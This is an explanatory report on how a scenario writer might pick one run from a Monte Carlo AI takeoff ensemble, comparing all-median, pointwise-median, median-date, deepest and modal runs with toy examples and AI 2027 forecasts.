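# Choosing which simulated run of a Monte Carlo AI takeoff model to narrate

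## What a takeoff ensemble contains and what a story takes from it

A Monte Carlo model of AI takeoff simulates how AI might advance from its present abilities to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, such as how quickly research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. In the Monte Carlo method, the program draws a value for each input at random from a range the modeller finds plausible, then simulates the history that follows. It repeats this thousands of times with fresh draws. Each simulated history is a run, and all the runs together are the ensemble. Forecasters use the share of runs in which an event happens as its probability, so if AI automates coding before 2030 in 60% of the runs, the forecast for that event is 60%.

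A scenario writer tells a single history with dates, which this report calls the narrated run whether or not a model produced it. In *AI 2027*, the best-known example, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI taking over coding and going on to superintelligence within the year 2027. They published forecasting models alongside the story and warned on its front page that it depicted "one of many possible futures". A writer can reduce thousands of runs to one in several ways, which affect the forecast differently.

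### From three numbers to an ensemble

A very small model shows the mechanics. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of the automated coder (AC) from three parameters. The three researchers belong to the AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027. The AC is a milestone, meaning a defined capability level, and they define it as reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

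The first parameter is today's coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's engineers. The second is the time it takes for uplift minus one to double, and the third is the uplift at which the AC has arrived. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x, five months and 20x. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

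That is one run, and all three inputs are uncertain. For present uplift, Kokotajlo considered a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which found 1.04x to 1.2x (METR thought these numbers were too low), and an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic, which averaged 4x. Using 1.2x in the formula and leaving the rest unchanged delays the AC to about May 2029, while using 4x puts it in September 2027. A Monte Carlo version replaces each of the three numbers with a probability distribution, draws one value from each, calculates the date, stores it and repeats the process. After ten thousand rounds, the stored dates form a distribution.

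The larger models differ mainly in how much they simulate in each run. At each time step, they update the supply of computing power, the researchers' productivity and the AI's skills, so each run is a trajectory with dates for several milestones.

### A toy ensemble, and how to describe it

Real takeoff models have many parameters and change every few months, so a fixed toy ensemble makes it easier to compare ways of choosing a run. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not a forecast.

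Each run in the toy ensemble consists of two quantities. T1 is the number of years until the coding milestone. T2 is the takeoff length, the number of years from the coding milestone to superintelligence. Both are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the ordinary bell curve. T1 has a median of 4 and a log standard deviation of 0.8, while T2 has a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 1.0. The logarithms have a correlation of 0.6. To produce a run, draw two independent numbers Z1 and Z2 from a standard bell curve and compute:

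ln T1 = ln 4 + 0.8 × Z1

ln T2 = 0.6 × Z1 + 0.8 × Z2

The 0.8 in the second line is √(1 − 0.6²), which keeps the log standard deviation of T2 at 1.0. It matches the 0.8 in the first line only by coincidence. If the draw is Z1 = −0.5 and Z2 = 1, the coding milestone arrives after 2.7 years and takeoff lasts 1.6 years, so superintelligence arrives 4.3 years from the start. If the draw is Z1 = 1 and Z2 = −0.5, the milestone arrives after 8.9 years and takeoff lasts 1.2 years.

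| Years | 10th percentile | Mode | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, time to the coding milestone | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| T2, takeoff length | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Ten percent of the runs fall below the 10th percentile, and half fall below the median, or 50th percentile. The mode is the value around which the runs are most concentrated. In a symmetrical bell curve, the mode and the median are the same. Here they are far apart because neither quantity can fall below zero but both can be very large, which creates a long right tail that pulls the median and the mean above the mode.

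Forecasts of AI milestones usually have the same lopsided shape, with a long tail of late dates. As a member of the AI Futures Project explained to a reader, one cause is that growth in computing power and human labour slows the further out one projects, which spreads the late runs over many years.

Each row of the table describes a marginal distribution, the spread of one quantity alone. The table omits the joint distribution, which describes how the two quantities vary together, including their correlation. In the toy ensemble, both quantities fall below their medians in about 35% of runs, which combine an early coding milestone with a short takeoff. If T1 and T2 were independent, the figure would be 25%, but every number in the table would be the same.

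### What the main models sample and report

Two older models start from computing power. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI, both use the human brain as an anchor to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with general human-level ability. They then split AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a better algorithm counts like extra chips. Automating tasks speeds up research, which leads to further automation. The uncertain inputs include the training requirement and the compute gap between 20% and full automation. The outputs are the dates when AI reaches different levels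 of automation and the speed of progress between them.

Davidson's model put human-level AI in 2040 with its original settings, and it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. GATE gives 2034 when every parameter is set to its median. The 2034 date comes from a single run, so it may differ from the median date of an ensemble.

The timelines forecast that accompanied AI 2027 reported the date of a slightly different coding milestone, the superhuman coder (SC), which is an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work far faster and more cheaply than a human. One of its two methods estimated when AI would max out a benchmark of research tasks, then added time to close the remaining gaps between that AI and the SC. The other extrapolated AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate (here 80%), measured by how long the task takes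 a skilled human.

In outline, a run of the time-horizon method started with a horizon of 15 minutes. The program drew a doubling time, with a central value of 4.5 months and 80% of the draws between 2.5 and 9 months. It also drew a shape for the curve: in about 40% of the runs the doubling time stayed constant, and in about another 40% each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The program counted doublings until the horizon reached the forecaster's threshold for the SC, added some months for the new AI to become cheap, and then shortened the whole interval to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

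The shape of the growth curve mattered a great deal. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, set his threshold at tasks that take around ten years, about 16 doublings from the 15-minute start if a working year has 2,000 hours. With a central doubling time of 4.5 months, reaching that threshold takes 6.1 years at a constant pace and 3.1 years if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, both before the later adjustments. The accelerating curve can never take longer than 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), however high the threshold, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. The first version of the model used the same 15-minute start and 10% reduction in every run, so the spread of the ensemble reflected no uncertainty about either.

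The timelines forecast stopped at the SC. A separate takeoff forecast took the SC as given and estimated the time from there to superintelligence. For each stage, it estimated how long human researchers alone would need, then divided by the speed-up from AI. The story drew on this forecast for its takeoff, which *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) summarises as running from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Because the two models were separate, neither ensemble contained the joint distribution of milestone date and takeoff length.

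The AI Futures Model of December 2025 closed that gap by simulating the whole course with one set of formulas. Its first stage ends with the AC. This stage originally still relied on METR's time-horizon trend, but it also simulated slower growth in computing power and labour and the gradual automation of research. The second stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which makes all human researchers at an AI company obsolete. A SAR differs from an AC mostly in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The third stage leads to the top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence.

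Some runs go from the SAR to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more chips. The outcome depends largely on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Each forecaster enters their own parameter estimates into the model, so each has a separate ensemble. In Lifland's ensemble of December 2025, takeoff from AC to superintelligence took less than one year in 26% of runs and less than three years in 43%, so it lasted longer than three years in most runs. In his own forecast, he raised the two probabilities to 30% and 60%, partly because the model omits the automation of hardware production. He also moved his median coding date from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. These adjusted figures, which the project calls "all-things-considered" forecasts,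 are the ones that get quoted, but they don't come from a set of runs.

His caution about mistakes is well founded. The AI Futures Project's median for full coding automation moved three to five years later between the AI 2027 models and the December 2025 model, and the project attributes the change in its views more to better modelling than to new evidence. Random draws cover uncertainty about parameters but not the possibility that the equations are wrong.

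### Where the forecasts stand

Kokotajlo's median for the AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and then to November 2027 in August 2026. Lifland and colleagues published these all-things-considered forecasts for the AC in August, on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
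|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's row shows the right tail clearly, with the 10th percentile two and a half years before the median and the 90th four decades after it. The three forecasters differ by at most five months at the early end and by up to forty years at the late end.

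Less than three months later, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted an estimate from METR into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3x to 3x unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Even Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive of the August set, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026.

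All the authors now expect the SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Lifland's median for the SAR had been about 2030. The November headline forecast is for a later milestone than the August table covers, but a SAR can do all of a company's research, including coding, so Lifland's and Halstead's August medians for the AC are now out of date.

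Some of the November numbers come from filtering the old ensemble. The filter left the parameter distributions unchanged and discarded every run that failed to match the 1.7x speed-up. The median SAR date among the remaining runs was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 moved the dates later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The filtered result deserves less weight than its precision suggests, because it comes from a thin tail of an ensemble that had just failed a test, and the analysis of why it failed is presented as highly preliminary.

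The evidence behind the update is also hard to check. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted as proprietary the most important data in METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but still put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

### One value for everything

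A story has to pick single values from the ensemble's distributions. A fictional company dismisses its programmers in a particular month, and superintelligence follows a definite number of months later. In the toy ensemble, about 10% of runs have a T1 within a tenth of its median, about 8% have a T2 within a tenth of its median, and only about 1% have both. So even a story that uses both medians differs from about 99% of runs by more than that margin on the date, the speed or both. These are only two quantities, and AI 2027 also had to settle what governments do, for which it needed two endings.

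In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland described a trade-off in which vague statements are more likely to come true, but specific hypotheses are worth gaming out even when a particular one is unlikely. Any fully detailed history will be improbable, so a low probability is no reason to prefer one run to another. The writer still has to pick one date for the coding milestone and one length for the takeoff, while the forecast gives a spread for each and a correlation between them.

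## The median run

The obvious compromise is to tell the run in the middle. A set of single numbers has one median, but a run is a whole history, and there is more than one way to find the middle of a set of histories. "The median run" can mean any of these:

- The all-median run comes from setting every parameter to its median and simulating once.
- The pointwise median curve takes, at each date, the median value across all runs.
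- A run with the median date reaches a chosen milestone on the date by which half of the runs have reached it.
- The deepest run is the one that other runs most often surround over its whole course.

Five invented runs, few enough to check by hand, show how far apart these can be. Dates are in years from the start.

| Run | Coding milestone | Superintelligence | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|---|
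| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The median coding date is year 4, the median date of superintelligence is year 7, and the median takeoff length is one year. If the model's two parameters are the coding date and the takeoff length, the all-median run reaches superintelligence in year 5, after a one-year takeoff. The pointwise median curve reaches it in year 7, after a three-year takeoff. Run C has the median coding date, but its six-year takeoff is the slowest of the five, and it reaches superintelligence last, in year 10. The deepest run is B, which has a four-year takeoff. A writer could call any of these "the median run" in good faith, so the takeoff in the story could last anywhere from one to six years.

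### Every parameter at its median

The all-median run takes the least computation, since it needs only one simulation. It obeys the model's equations, so every event in it has a cause inside the model, and a modeller can change one input at a time to see its effect. The AI Futures Project used it this way in December 2025, comparing two all-median runs to explain why its new model put the superhuman coder (SC) about five years later than one version of the AI 2027 model. It attributed about two years to weaker speed-ups from AI before the SC, and about a year each to revised parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and labour, and the computing power that experiments need.

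The all-median run is less reliable as a forecast, because its dates generally differ from the ensemble's median dates. In the toy ensemble, it reaches the coding milestone after 4 years and superintelligence after 5. The median time to superintelligence across all runs is about 5.3 years, and only about 47% of runs reach it by year 5.

The cause is the long right tail, which lets a stage finish much further after its median than before it. In the toy ensemble, the error must go in this direction. Write x for ln T1 − ln 4 and y for ln T2, so that the total time is 4eˣ + eʸ. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, this total is never less than 5e^((4x + y)/5). The exponent follows a bell curve centred on zero, so it is positive in half of the runs, and all of those take longer than five years. Some of the remaining runs do too, such as one with an early coding milestone at 2.4 years and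 a takeoff of 6.7 years. More than half of the runs therefore exceed five years, so the median does too.

Correlation between T1 and T2 reduces the gap between the median total and the sum of their medians. If T1 and T2 were independent, the median total would be about 5.6 years. With the toy model's correlation of 0.6, it is 5.3 years. With perfect correlation, it would be exactly 5 years, because T1 and T2 would then be above or below their medians together.

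The gap grows as a model adds stages. In a model with ten independent stages, each with a median of 0.5 years and a log standard deviation of 1, the medians add up to 5 years. But the median total is roughly 7.5 years, and only about one run in eight finishes within 5. A writer who gives each stage its median length therefore tells a story that is faster than most runs, even though no single stage looks fast.

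A computational physicist who reviewed the AI 2027 timelines code examined the model mainly through its central parameter values, reasoning that a simulation with all the best guesses should look reasonable. He later added a caveat that lognormal sampling makes this only an approximation, since the median of a sum of two lognormal quantities is larger than the sum of their medians.

The size and direction of the error depend on the model. Multiplying lognormal quantities causes no error, because their logarithms add and are symmetrically distributed. If a milestone arrives by whichever of two independent routes is faster, the all-median run is too late. If each route has a median of 4 years, the all-median run reaches the milestone in year 4, but three-quarters of the runs have reached it by then, because both routes take longer than 4 years in only a quarter of them.

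### The gap in a published model

The AI Futures Project's January 2026 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the median arrival date and the "arrival date with median parameters" separately, and warns that the two can differ significantly. Lifland's forecasts give a rough idea of the size of the gap. His own median for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) was January 2035, which he described as 1.5 years earlier than the model's output, so the median of his ensemble was mid-2036.

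By default, the model's website displayed a run at Lifland's median parameters, which several newspapers mistook for Kokotajlo's forecast. One such report, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. If that date came from the default display, the all-median run reached superintelligence at least a year and a half before the ensemble's median date for the TED-AI, which is a lower milestone. The exact gap is uncertain because the dates are rounded and come from separate publications, but adding up stages with skewed durations would produce a gap in this direction.

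Runs can differ not only in their dates but also in whether better research taste alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. At Lifland's median parameters, it is not. If taste were the only thing improving after AI had taken over all the research, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the one before. However, the AI Futures Project found that successive doublings would get faster in 38% of his runs. In 17%, they would speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. A story based on the all-median run would leave out this self-sustaining acceleration, although it is possible in more than a third of the ensemble. These figures are from December 2025. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added to the model the training that companies need to do before they can benefit from better software,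 which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Some inputs have no useful median. In the time-horizon method behind AI 2027, one such input is the shape of the growth curve, because there is no halfway point between steady and accelerating growth. The AI Futures Project therefore set the other inputs to their medians and gave two dates for the superhuman coder (SC), January 2027 with accelerating growth and twenty months later, in September 2028, with steady growth.

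The result can also depend on how the modeller writes down the parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model in which α governs the returns to research labour and ζ governs the returns to computing power. The program draws the sum of α and ζ, between 0.8 and 1, and labour's share of that sum, between 0.12 and 0.35, then calculates α and ζ from them. A run with the sum and the share at their medians could differ from a run with α and ζ at their medians, though both would be "all-median".

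With many parameters, an all-median run is also unlike almost any run in the ensemble. If a model has 33 independent parameters, about 97% of its runs have at least one parameter below its 5th percentile or above its 95th. The AI Futures Model correlates some of its parameters, so its exact figure would differ. An all-median run therefore gives readers a history without the few surprises that a typical run contains, such as unusually scarce computing power or unusually quick gains in research taste.

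### The median at every date

Forecasters often plot an ensemble as a line through the median value at each date. If capability never falls in any run, this line reaches each capability level on the median date at which the runs reach it.

This can be proved for any level L. A run that has reached L stays at or above it, so the runs at or above L on a given date are those that reached L on or before that date. The median value on that date is at least L when at least half of the runs are at or above L, if the median of an even number of runs is defined as the higher of the two middle values. The median curve therefore first reaches L on the date by which half of the runs have reached it, which is the median arrival date.

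The proof does not depend on the shape of the runs or the distributions of the parameters. It also works for other percentiles, so the 90th-percentile capability curve reaches each level on that level's 10th-percentile date. The proof fails if capability can decrease, for example in a model where a war destroys data centres. A run may then pass L and drop back below it, and the median curve can reach L later than the median date on which runs first reach it.

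This curve gets all the milestone dates right, unlike the all-median run, but gets the time between them wrong. In the toy ensemble, it reaches the coding milestone at 4 years and superintelligence at about 5.3, so its takeoff lasts 1.3 years. That is the difference between two median dates, while the median takeoff length is 1 year. About 60% of runs have a shorter takeoff than the curve's.

The mismatch arises because different runs can be the median at different milestones. In the table of five runs, run C sets the median for coding at year 4, but it reaches superintelligence last, and run B sets that median at year 7. The curve therefore has a three-year takeoff, which none of the five runs has. A story that follows the curve would describe a history that the model never produced and might not be able to produce.

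Lifland's December 2025 ensemble shows how slow such a curve can look. The median arrival dates were late 2030 for the automated coder (AC) and mid-2036 for the TED-AI, so the pointwise median curve would put more than five years between them. Yet in 43% of the same runs, it took less than three years to get from the AC to superintelligence, a later milestone than the TED-AI.

Averages don't have this problem, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In the toy ensemble, the average date of superintelligence is just over 7 years, which is the average coding date plus the average takeoff length. But the late tail pulls all three averages well above their values in most runs, and a single run that never reaches superintelligence makes the average date infinite.

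### Runs that never arrive

A modeller can compute a median date for a milestone even when some runs never reach it, as long as those runs stay in the count. The usual method is to treat their dates as later than all the others. If more than half of the runs never reach the milestone, it has no median date, and the pointwise median curve never reaches that level.

Suppose progress hits a permanent wall before the coding milestone in 20% of runs, and the other 80% follow the toy ensemble. The median of all runs is then the 62.5th percentile of the runs that reach the milestone, so the median coding date moves from 4 years to about 5.2, and the median superintelligence date from 5.3 to about 6.8. A modeller who leaves out the failed runs still gets 4 and 5.3, but those forecasts are conditional on there being no wall.

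The takeoff on the pointwise median curve also lengthens, from 1.3 years to 1.6, even though takeoff is no slower in any run that has one. The added failures push both median dates towards the late tail, where the dates are more spread out. The median takeoff length stays at one year because it excludes runs that never reach the coding milestone, which have no takeoff to measure. A run that reaches the coding milestone but never reaches superintelligence should still be counted, with a takeoff of unlimited length.

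If the wall is a yes-or-no input with a 20% chance of "yes", its median value is "no", so the all-median run has no wall. The run would be the same if the chance were 0% or 49%.

Simulations also have to end at some date. The AI Futures Project runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but acknowledges that longer extrapolations are more likely to depart from reality. A run that hasn't reached a milestone by the final date may reach it later or never. Either way, the median date is the same, as long as it falls before the simulation ends.

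### A run with the median date

A writer who wants a defensible date and a history that the model actually produced can choose a run that reaches the coding milestone near the median date. There are usually many such runs. In 10,000 runs of the toy ensemble, about 100 reach the milestone within half a month of the median.

Those hundred runs share a coding date but differ widely in takeoff length. When T1 equals its median, Z1 is zero, and the formula for takeoff length reduces to ln T2 = 0.8 × Z2. The median takeoff is still one year, but the middle 80% of these runs have takeoffs between about 0.36 and 2.8 years, compared with 0.28 to 3.6 across the whole ensemble. Fixing the coding date removes only 36% (the square of the 0.6 correlation) of the variance in log takeoff length, so a writer who picks the run closest to the median date leaves the speed of the takeoff largely to chance.

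Matching the date of superintelligence instead doesn't solve the problem, because a run with a late coding milestone and a fast takeoff can reach superintelligence on the same date as a run with an early milestone and a slow takeoff. Among toy runs that reach superintelligence at 5.3 years, the middle 80% have takeoffs lasting from about five months to 2.2 years.

The same effect appears in the parameters of METR's model. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is in 2032. METR found that two parameters affect this date the most: how quickly further software improvements become harder to find, and how much more capable AI must become to automate a larger share of the work. A run can reach 99% automation in 2032 because improvements quickly get harder to find but the work is easy to automate, or because the reverse is true, and those two runs would make quite different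 stories.

Labour's share of research output hardly affects the arrival date in METR's model, because automated labour and computing power both grow quickly. Knowing that a run arrives in 2032 therefore barely helps to predict its labour share. Other features do vary with the date, such as computing power per human or AI coder. It is much lower than today's in runs that arrive around 2030, and about the same as today's in runs that arrive around 2035. Choosing a run with the median date approximately fixes such features but leaves others, such as labour share, close to random.

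### The most central whole run

Statisticians have a way to rank whole curves from the centre of a set outwards. Sara López-Pintado and Juan Romo introduced one such measure, band depth, in *On the Concept of Depth for Functional Data* (2009). Its simplest version compares each run with pairs of other runs:

1. Plot capability against time for every run.
2. Take two runs and shade the area between them. This is their band. If the two curves cross, the upper and lower edges of the band swap from one run to the other.
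3. Check whether a third run stays inside the band at every date.
4. Repeat this for all pairs. The share of bands that contain a run is its depth, and the run with the greatest depth is the median run.

The full definition also counts bands that have the run itself as an edge, but this adds the same amount to every run's score, so it doesn't change the ranking. Some versions form each band from three or more runs. METR's charts show 40 sampled runs, which would give 780 pairs to check.

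When capability only rises, a run stays inside a band if it reaches every level no earlier than the faster edge and no later than the slower edge. The five runs in the table can therefore be ranked from their two dates alone. For each run, the other four form six pairs, and each pair defines a band. Run B reaches the coding milestone in year 3 and superintelligence in year 7, which puts it inside two bands, the one between A and C and the one between A and E. Run D lies only between A and E. No band contains A or E, because they are the first and last to reach the coding milestone, and none contains C, because it is the last to reach superintelligence. Run C gets the lowest possible score even though it has the median coding date, so depth can be used to identify an unusual run that looks typical on a single date.

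In a large ensemble with many crossing curves, few bands contain any run at every date, and many runs tie. López-Pintado and Romo also defined a less strict version of the measure, which uses the proportion of time a run spends inside each band.

Ying Sun and Marc Genton turned the ranking into a chart in *Functional Boxplots* (2011), adapting the ordinary boxplot, which shows a median, a box around the middle half of the data and whiskers on either side:

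1. Rank the runs by depth and draw the deepest one as the median line.
2. Take the deepest half of the runs and shade the area from the lowest to the highest of them at each date. This is the central region, which corresponds to the box.
3. At each date, extend the region above and below by 1.5 times its height to set the fences.
4. Mark any run that crosses a fence, even briefly, as an outlier.
5. Draw the whiskers at the highest and lowest values that the remaining runs reach at each date.

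The line in the middle of the chart is a single run that the model produced, so its dates and speeds are consistent with each other. The edges of the shaded region, like the pointwise median curve, combine values from different runs, so a scenario writer shouldn't treat the upper edge as a "fast scenario".

The deepest run may not have a median date or a median takeoff. Run B reaches the coding milestone a year before the median, and its takeoff lasts four years, compared with a median of one. In large ensembles, the deepest run is usually closer to the medians. Ranking the toy ensemble's runs by their two dates gives a deepest run that reaches the coding milestone after about four years and superintelligence a little after five, close to the all-median run.

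The ranking also depends on which variable the writer chooses, since the most central run for AI capability may be far from the centre for computing power or for the number of AI workers. With the gentler version, the length of the chart matters too. If it extends to 2100, most of the score may come from decades after takeoff has finished in most runs. Using a logarithmic scale changes the fences but not the ranking, because depth uses only the order of the runs at each date.

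Depth measures how central a run is among the others, not how many of them resemble it. Suppose takeoff lasts a few months in about half of an ensemble's runs, decades in nearly all the rest, and something in between in a handful. Those few runs can score highest because they lie between the fast and slow takeoffs, even though almost no other runs resemble them.

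## The modal run

A writer who wants to narrate the most likely history rather than the middle one needs a mode instead of a median. The mode can be for one date, a whole history, or each event in turn. The modal year is the calendar year in which a milestone is most likely to arrive. The joint mode is the combination of values around which the runs are most densely clustered when all the quantities are considered together. A stepwise modal story starts in the present and keeps adding the most likely next event, given everything that has happened so far.

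In the toy ensemble, these choices lead to different histories. The last row repeats the all-median run for comparison.

| Way of choosing | Coding milestone | Takeoff length | Superintelligence | Runs that reach superintelligence sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal date of the coding milestone | 2.1 years | left open | left open | – |
| Stepwise modal story | 2.1 years | 3.9 months | 2.4 years | 16% |
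| Joint mode | 1.3 years | 2.7 months | 1.5 years | 6% |
| All-median run | 4 years | 1 year | 5 years | 47% |

### One milestone, one year

The toy coding milestone arrives in the second year in about 15% of runs, in the third year in 17% and in the fourth in 14%. The third year is therefore the modal year, but only by a small margin, and 83% of runs fall outside it. The smooth distribution peaks at 2.1 years, which is only the 21st percentile, so about four in five runs take longer.

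Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note they added to AI 2027 in November 2025 that the year in the title was a modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. In a reply under Randaly's critique, *Comments on "AI 2027"* (2025), Lifland wrote that each of the scenario's authors gave the superhuman coder (SC) at least a 20% chance of arriving by 2027. Kokotajlo gave it nearly 50%, with a median of early 2028.

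For other forecasters, the peak and the median were further apart. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay in which Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives his own views, cited the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, whose distributions for human-level AI peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031.

A shared modal year can also hide wide disagreement. Schwarz acknowledged in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that all the model-based forecasts published with AI 2027 had 2027 among the most likely years for the SC. But the median was 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for Schwarz's own group, the forecasting company FutureSearch.

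Such forecasts differ mainly in their late tails, which have little effect on the mode. Adding a permanent wall to 20% of toy runs delays the median coding date by more than a year, but the third year is still the mode. Greater uncertainty can even make the mode earlier. Raising the log standard deviation of T1 from 0.8 to 1.0 leaves the median at 4 years but moves the mode from 2.1 years to 1.5.

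Lifland thought it unclear whether the median or the modal year was better for a story, provided that the forecaster gives the milestone a substantial chance of arriving by the modal year. In the same discussion, Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote the scenario, called AI 2027 "not a median forecast but a modal forecast", by which he meant a plausible story for the faster side of what the team expected. Lifland's argument is a fair defence of the date, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the story, because a modal year describes only one milestone.

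### The likeliest whole run

The joint mode of T1 and T2 can be derived from the distribution of their logarithms. In the toy ensemble, this distribution is a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the log-medians, μ = (ln 4, 0). Its covariance matrix Σ has the variances, 0.64 and 1.00, on the diagonal and the covariance, 0.6 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.48, off the diagonal.

Converting from logarithms to years divides the density of runs by T1 × T2, because a late year covers a thinner slice of the logarithmic scale than an early one. If x is the pair (ln T1, ln T2), the logarithm of the density in years is, apart from a constant:

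−x₁ − x₂ − ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

At the peak, the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are both zero. This gives Σ⁻¹(x − μ) = −u, where u is a vector of ones. Multiplying both sides by Σ and rearranging gives the joint mode:

x = μ − Σu

Each quantity therefore drops below its log-median by its own variance plus its covariance with the other:

ln T1 = ln 4 − (0.64 + 0.48) ≈ 0.27, so T1 ≈ 1.3 years

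ln T2 = 0 − (0.48 + 1.00) = −1.48, so T2 ≈ 0.23 years, or 2.7 months

If T1 and T2 were independent, the joint mode would combine their separate modes, 2.1 years and 4.4 months. Because they are positively correlated, more runs fall in the small region where both times are short, which raises the density of runs there. In fewer than 3% of all runs, both times are shorter than at the joint mode.

Adding stages makes the joint mode more extreme. In the earlier example of ten independent stages, setting every stage to its mode gives a total of about 1.8 years, whereas the median total is roughly 7.5 years. Fewer than one run in a thousand finishes that quickly.

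### A mode that changes with the units

The joint mode also depends on how the modeller measures time. If the modeller uses logarithms of years instead of years, the density is not divided by T1 × T2, so the terms −x₁ and −x₂ drop out of the formula and the peak moves to μ, where T1 and T2 equal their medians. If the modeller uses speeds, the inverses of the two times, the peak is at μ + Σu, as far from μ as the peak for years but in the opposite direction.

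| What the modeller measures | Coding milestone | Takeoff length | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1.3 years | 2.7 months | 1.5 years |
| Logarithms of years | 4 years | 1 year | 5 years |
| Speeds (1/T1 and 1/T2) | 12.3 years | 4.4 years | 16.7 years |

Every row uses the same ensemble, and only the definition of "close together" differs. If a run counts as close to a candidate when both of its times are within a month of the candidate's, about 0.6% of runs are close to the joint mode in years and 0.2% are close to the all-median run. If both times must instead be within 10% of the candidate's, 0.3% of runs are close to the joint mode in years and 1% are close to the all-median run.

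Unlike the mode, the median doesn't depend on the scale, since half of the runs reach the coding milestone within four years on any of these scales. The modal year is unambiguous only because people agree to count time in calendar years. Many quantities in a takeoff model have no agreed scale. In the AXRP interview, Lifland explained that his model relates the time horizon to the logarithm of effective compute. The most likely amount of effective compute generally differs from the amount that corresponds to the most likely logarithm.

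### The likeliest next step

Few writers would calculate a joint mode, and many would instead ask what happens next. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they wrote AI 2027 this way, working one period at a time from the present to the ending, then scrapped the draft and started again.

In the toy ensemble, a stepwise writer first puts the coding milestone at 2.1 years. In a run with that date, Z1 is −0.8, so the logarithm of the takeoff length has a mean of −0.48 and a variance of 0.64. The most likely takeoff length is then e^(−0.48 − 0.64) ≈ 0.33 years, or 3.9 months, so the writer puts superintelligence at 2.4 years.

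The writer fixes the first date before considering the second, so this isn't the most likely run overall. When dates are measured in years, runs are about 20% denser around the joint mode (the most likely pair of dates) than around this run. The most likely date for superintelligence is a little under three years, rather than 2.4.

This difference came up in the comments under *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post that compared the scenario's first predictions with events and found them about a month late. One commenter wrote that AI 2027 had always been faster than its authors' mode. Lifland replied that it had been faster than their median, but was close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 or 2028.

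Another commenter had understood from Kokotajlo that "mode" meant repeatedly picking the most likely next event. The commenter objected that, for a series of delays with long right tails, this gives a date that is systematically too early, because slow steps add more time than quick ones save. Someone else compared the procedure to a language model that always picks the most likely next word, which doesn't generally produce the most likely text.

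Lifland replied that he had meant only the most likely year for the SC. For most other decisions in a scenario, he thought the mode wasn't well defined. He described the writing as a mix of picking what felt most likely at each point, mostly without calculating it, and making sure the whole trajectory seemed plausible.

Harms had made a similar objection in MIRI's essay, arguing that imagining the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy, in which people plan a project as if nothing will go wrong. A hardware breakthrough can speed AI up, but firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation can slow it much more. He put the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the modal narrative and around 2030 or 2031 in the median one.

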